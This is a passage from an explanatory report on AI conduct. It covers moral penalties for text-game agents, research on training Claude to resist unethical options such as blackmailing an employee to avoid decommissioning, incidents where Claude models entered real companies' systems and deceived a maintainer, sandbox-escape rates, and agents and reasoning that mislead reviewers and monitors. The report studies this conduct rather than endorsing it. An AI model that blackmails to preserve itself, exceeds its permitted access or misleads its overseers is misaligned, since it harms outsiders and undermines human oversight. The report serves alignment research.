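The games' scores were a poor guide to acceptable conduct. In walkthroughs by human experts, 17.2% of the actions that earned points were immoral. For example, the player gets points for killing a lizard gruesomely but none for helping an old man.

As in the method of Yan and colleagues, a small language model suggested actions and the agent learned their Q-values. Hendrycks and colleagues added another language model, RoBERTa, which they had trained on everyday moral judgements. It read a short sentence such as "I take bottle." and gave it a score f(a) for how immoral it was. The agent then used the adjusted value

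Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) − γ if f(a) > τ, and Q′(s, a) = Q(s, a) otherwise,

where τ is a threshold and γ is the size of the penalty. If stealing the milk has a Q of 6 and walking to another shop has a Q of 4, a penalty of 10 lowers the theft to −4, and the agent walks. Hendrycks and colleagues used this value of γ throughout, which in practice banned any action that RoBERTa judged immoral.

The agents started from five different points in each game and had up to 100 actions per episode. The measure of harm adds up the seriousness of everything the player did to others.

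| Player | Harm | Share of the game completed |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without a penalty | 3.13 | 3.68% |
| Agent with RoBERTa's judgements | 1.90 | 3.64% |
| Agent with the researchers' own marks | 0.13 | 3.52% |
| Human expert | 14.12 | 100% |

RoBERTa's judgements reduced harm by 39% on average, and harm fell in 22 of the 25 games, with almost no loss of progress. (The paper's text gives a reduction of 64%, which doesn't match these averages.) But the agents completed less than 4% of the games, so the experiment provides little evidence about how much progress agents lose by behaving decently. An agent that got further would reach more of the points that the games award for bad behaviour, and would presumably miss some of them if bad behaviour were banned.

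Most of the remaining harm came from RoBERTa's mistakes, since replacing its judgements with the researchers' own labels nearly eliminated the harm. RoBERTa answered only 63.4% of the questions correctly on a hard test of moral judgement. Its input also included only the action and not the surrounding story, so it lacked information such as whose bottle the agent was taking.

Hendrycks and colleagues also tried deducting 0.5 from the reward for each act that RoBERTa judged immoral. Harm was 2.15 with this method, and still 1.26 when the researchers' own labels replaced RoBERTa's judgments. This is probably because an agent learns from a lower reward only after it has acted, while a penalty on Q applies the first time. An advantage of deducting from the reward is that the judge can take the consequences of the action into account.

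### Does training in good conduct carry over?

Current language models can recognize that theft is wrong without a separate judge. Developers train the acting model itself to behave well, but they can't cover every situation it will meet, so its conduct in new situations depends on whether that training carries over.

In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) studied this at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude. Their main test put Claude in fictional dilemmas where it worked as an agent and could reach its goal by unethical means. In one, Claude is about to be decommissioned and could blackmail an employee whose affair it has read about in emails. In the others, it could sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of cases on average. The researchers then trained it further on different sets of written examples.

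| Content of the examples | Amount of text | Misconduct in the test |
|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Claude resists temptation in similar dilemmas | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Claude resists and explains its values | 30 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Claude advises a person who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

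Examples that showed only the right action had surprisingly little effect, although they closely resembled the test. Adding reasons helped much more. Examples of Claude giving advice were the most efficient, even though Claude never has to act in them. In a typical one, Claude answers a question from a person who could reach a reasonable goal by breaking a norm or getting around oversight.

Training on advice also transferred better. On a broader automated audit of Claude's behaviour, the model trained on advice had the best overall score, while training on dilemmas like those in the test didn't reduce misconduct. Anthropic had trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on such dilemmas, and it hardly ever resorted to blackmail in the test. But it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 in situations far from its training, a problem that a developer who looked only at the blackmail test would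 have missed.

Training on advice isn't enough by itself, though. Claude had rewritten each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why. When Kutasov and colleagues left out this step, the misconduct rate was 19%, barely lower than without further training.

The researchers think the misconduct came from the model's prior. Claude's earlier training in good conduct consisted almost entirely of chats, so it gave little guidance to a model acting as an agent. The model seems to have treated the prompt as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as an AI in such a story would. One piece of evidence is that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more when the AI in a scenario had a name other than Claude. In one experiment, training on documents about the constitution and on invented stories about well-behaved AIs cut the rate of blackmail from 65% to 19%,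 although the stories were not about blackmail.

OpenAI had less success with this approach. Its paper *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports that training a model on documents about well-behaved AIs, rather than badly behaved ones, made no substantial difference in realistic tests of chats and agents. Effects did appear in situations close to those in the documents, but they tended to vanish after later reasoning training. Kutasov and colleagues, however, found that their improvements survived later reinforcement learning. The two groups used different documents, models and tests, so either result may be specific to its setting.

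A model's earlier reading also affects what it learns from examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on different documents about how they should behave, then gave both identical training in good conduct. The models adopted different values. This makes sense because a few examples can fit many rules. A robot trained to leave the milk on a neighbour's doorstep alone may have learned to respect property, to avoid annoying the neighbours or to stay away from doorsteps.

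In December 2026, Lindsey, of Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that training meant to make models behave as intended often generalises poorly, and that efforts to shape Claude's character have often changed its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is compatible with the results on advice, since Kutasov and colleagues saw the same narrowness when their examples resembled the test. Their successes also come mainly from older, smaller models and a limited set of scenarios. Anthropic has used their methods on every Claude model released since Opus 4.5, and some of those models still behaved badly in 2026.

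### Bad values or a misread situation

In July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models gained access to real companies' computer systems during security exercises. The model's task in each exercise was to retrieve a hidden piece of information from a practice target. According to the prompts, the models were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had left the connection open.

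Anthropic first reported in July that Claude had come across real systems and mistaken them for part of the exercise, like a robot that takes the neighbour's bottle for its owner's. After a longer investigation, Anthropic revised this account in September and named two faults, biased reasoning and recklessness. Biased reasoning means interpreting evidence in whatever way lets the model carry on, and recklessness means being willing to risk harm to finish the task.

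The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which kept writing that its surroundings were simulated. To check whether it could have recognized that they were real, the investigators showed each piece of evidence on its own to separate copies of the model. The copies judged that 79% of the pieces came from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly said it was dealing with real systems in only about 1% of its actions.

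A mistaken expectation should also weaken as evidence against it accumulates, but the model's grew stronger. The investigators went back to many points in the record and asked the model whether its actions might affect real systems. Just after it had committed to its plan, it said they might in up to 88% of its answers. By action 250 of almost 1,900, this had dropped to about 15%, and it stayed low for most of the remaining actions.

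Another experiment separated the model's reading of the situation from its values. The researchers returned to the point where the model was about to commit to its plan, added stronger signs that the systems were real, and let it continue many times. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but it went ahead about 45% of the time with or without these signs. It gave up the original plan only when a message stated outright that the machine was on the public internet, and in 22% of those runs it looked for a simulated way to do the same thing.

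Claude Opus 4.7 made a different mistake. It knew it had reached a real company with nearly the same name as the fictional target, but assumed without asking that the company was part of the exercise. Further proof that the company was real made no difference. The model approached the company's systems in about 69% of runs. A notice that access was not permitted reduced this to 23%, and a direct prohibition reduced it to zero. When the investigators asked who had given it permission, the model always conceded that its permission did not cover a real company.

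An unreleased research model once stopped by itself when it recognised a real company's name, but this is weak evidence of good judgement. When the investigators reran the exercise from that moment, the model stopped within ten actions only 5.5% of the time.

Anthropic therefore concludes that both the models' values and their reading of the evidence were at fault, to different degrees in different models. The two are hard to separate, because a strong drive to finish can bias a model towards reading the evidence in its own favour. The investigators also tried to determine the models' actual beliefs from their activations, but the results were only weakly suggestive.

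Anthropic found no single cause in the training either, but it identified two possible contributors. Many of Claude's training environments are simulations, so the model may have learned to assume that it is in one whenever it is unsure, a prior that is correct during training but dangerous afterwards. Anthropic also left some exercises out of the final training of Mythos 5, including impossible tasks that rewarded the model only for accepting failure. It now considers this a mistake. A version trained with more such exercises averaged 2.8 for biased reasoning on a scale from 1 to 10, where lower is better, compared with 4.1 for the released model.

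A prompt can also give a model permission to fail. The research model had started searching elsewhere after its practice target shut down. When the investigators changed its instructions to say that it could abandon a broken task without penalty, it stopped working on the task every time, within four turns of losing the target. An ordinary reminder of the limits quickly became less effective. Mythos 5 stopped 90% of the time when the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40% when it came three turns earlier.

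### Where conduct stands now

After the incidents, Anthropic built simulated tests to see how its other models behave. One is a security exercise that the model can solve only by going outside the permitted systems. In that exercise, a severely harmful act means something like deceiving a person or breaking into an outsider's system. Another test gives the model ordinary programming work that it can't complete without breaking out of its sandbox, the closed-off area it is supposed to stay in. In both tests, a decent agent would stop and report that the task is impossible.

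| Model | Severely harmful act in the security exercise | Attempt to leave the sandbox |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21% | 56% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 27% | 70% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 22% | 48% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 39% | 35% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 82% | 59% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 12% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 31% | 15% |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | 33% | 0% |

Attempts to leave the sandbox have become rarer. The security exercise shows no such trend, and Mythos 5 did exceptionally badly on it. Mythos 5.1 shows that restraint in one test doesn't guarantee restraint in the other. The rates are probably higher than in normal use, because an automated auditor adapts each scenario to bring out misconduct.

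Bad habits learned in training can carry over too. In a simulation of a different incident, none of these eight models attacked an outside company, but a version of Opus 4.8 that researchers had deliberately trained in environments that reward cheating attacked one in 38% of runs.

Less dramatic misconduct is harder to measure. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes one researcher's experience with agents whose persuasive write-ups lead reviewers to believe that unfinished work is finished. Occasionally this fooled even a reviewer instructed to look for that exact kind of cheating. Automatic monitors can also be misled. One of Anthropic's monitors flagged only about 1% of Mythos 5's actions in the incident, because the model's written reasoning led the monitor to treat nothing as real. When the investigators removed the reasoning, the monitor flagged about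 half of the actions.

In every run of the simulated security exercise where the model committed a severely harmful act, it had described its surroundings as at least partly fake. They were fake, but that does not seem to excuse the model, given a separate incident at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI). According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Mythos 5 went beyond the limits of an exercise in 9 of 43 runs and affected real people and organisations. In the worst case, it tried to deceive a software maintainer who had nothing to do with the test, though UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that no real harm resulted.

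*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) then studied the model in replicas of that exercise. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. But it also frequently attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that attacking would harm real people. The problem was especially marked in Mythos 5, and other companies' models showed similar results. The researchers recommend that testers treat misconduct as important evidence even when a model has written that its surroundings are simulated.
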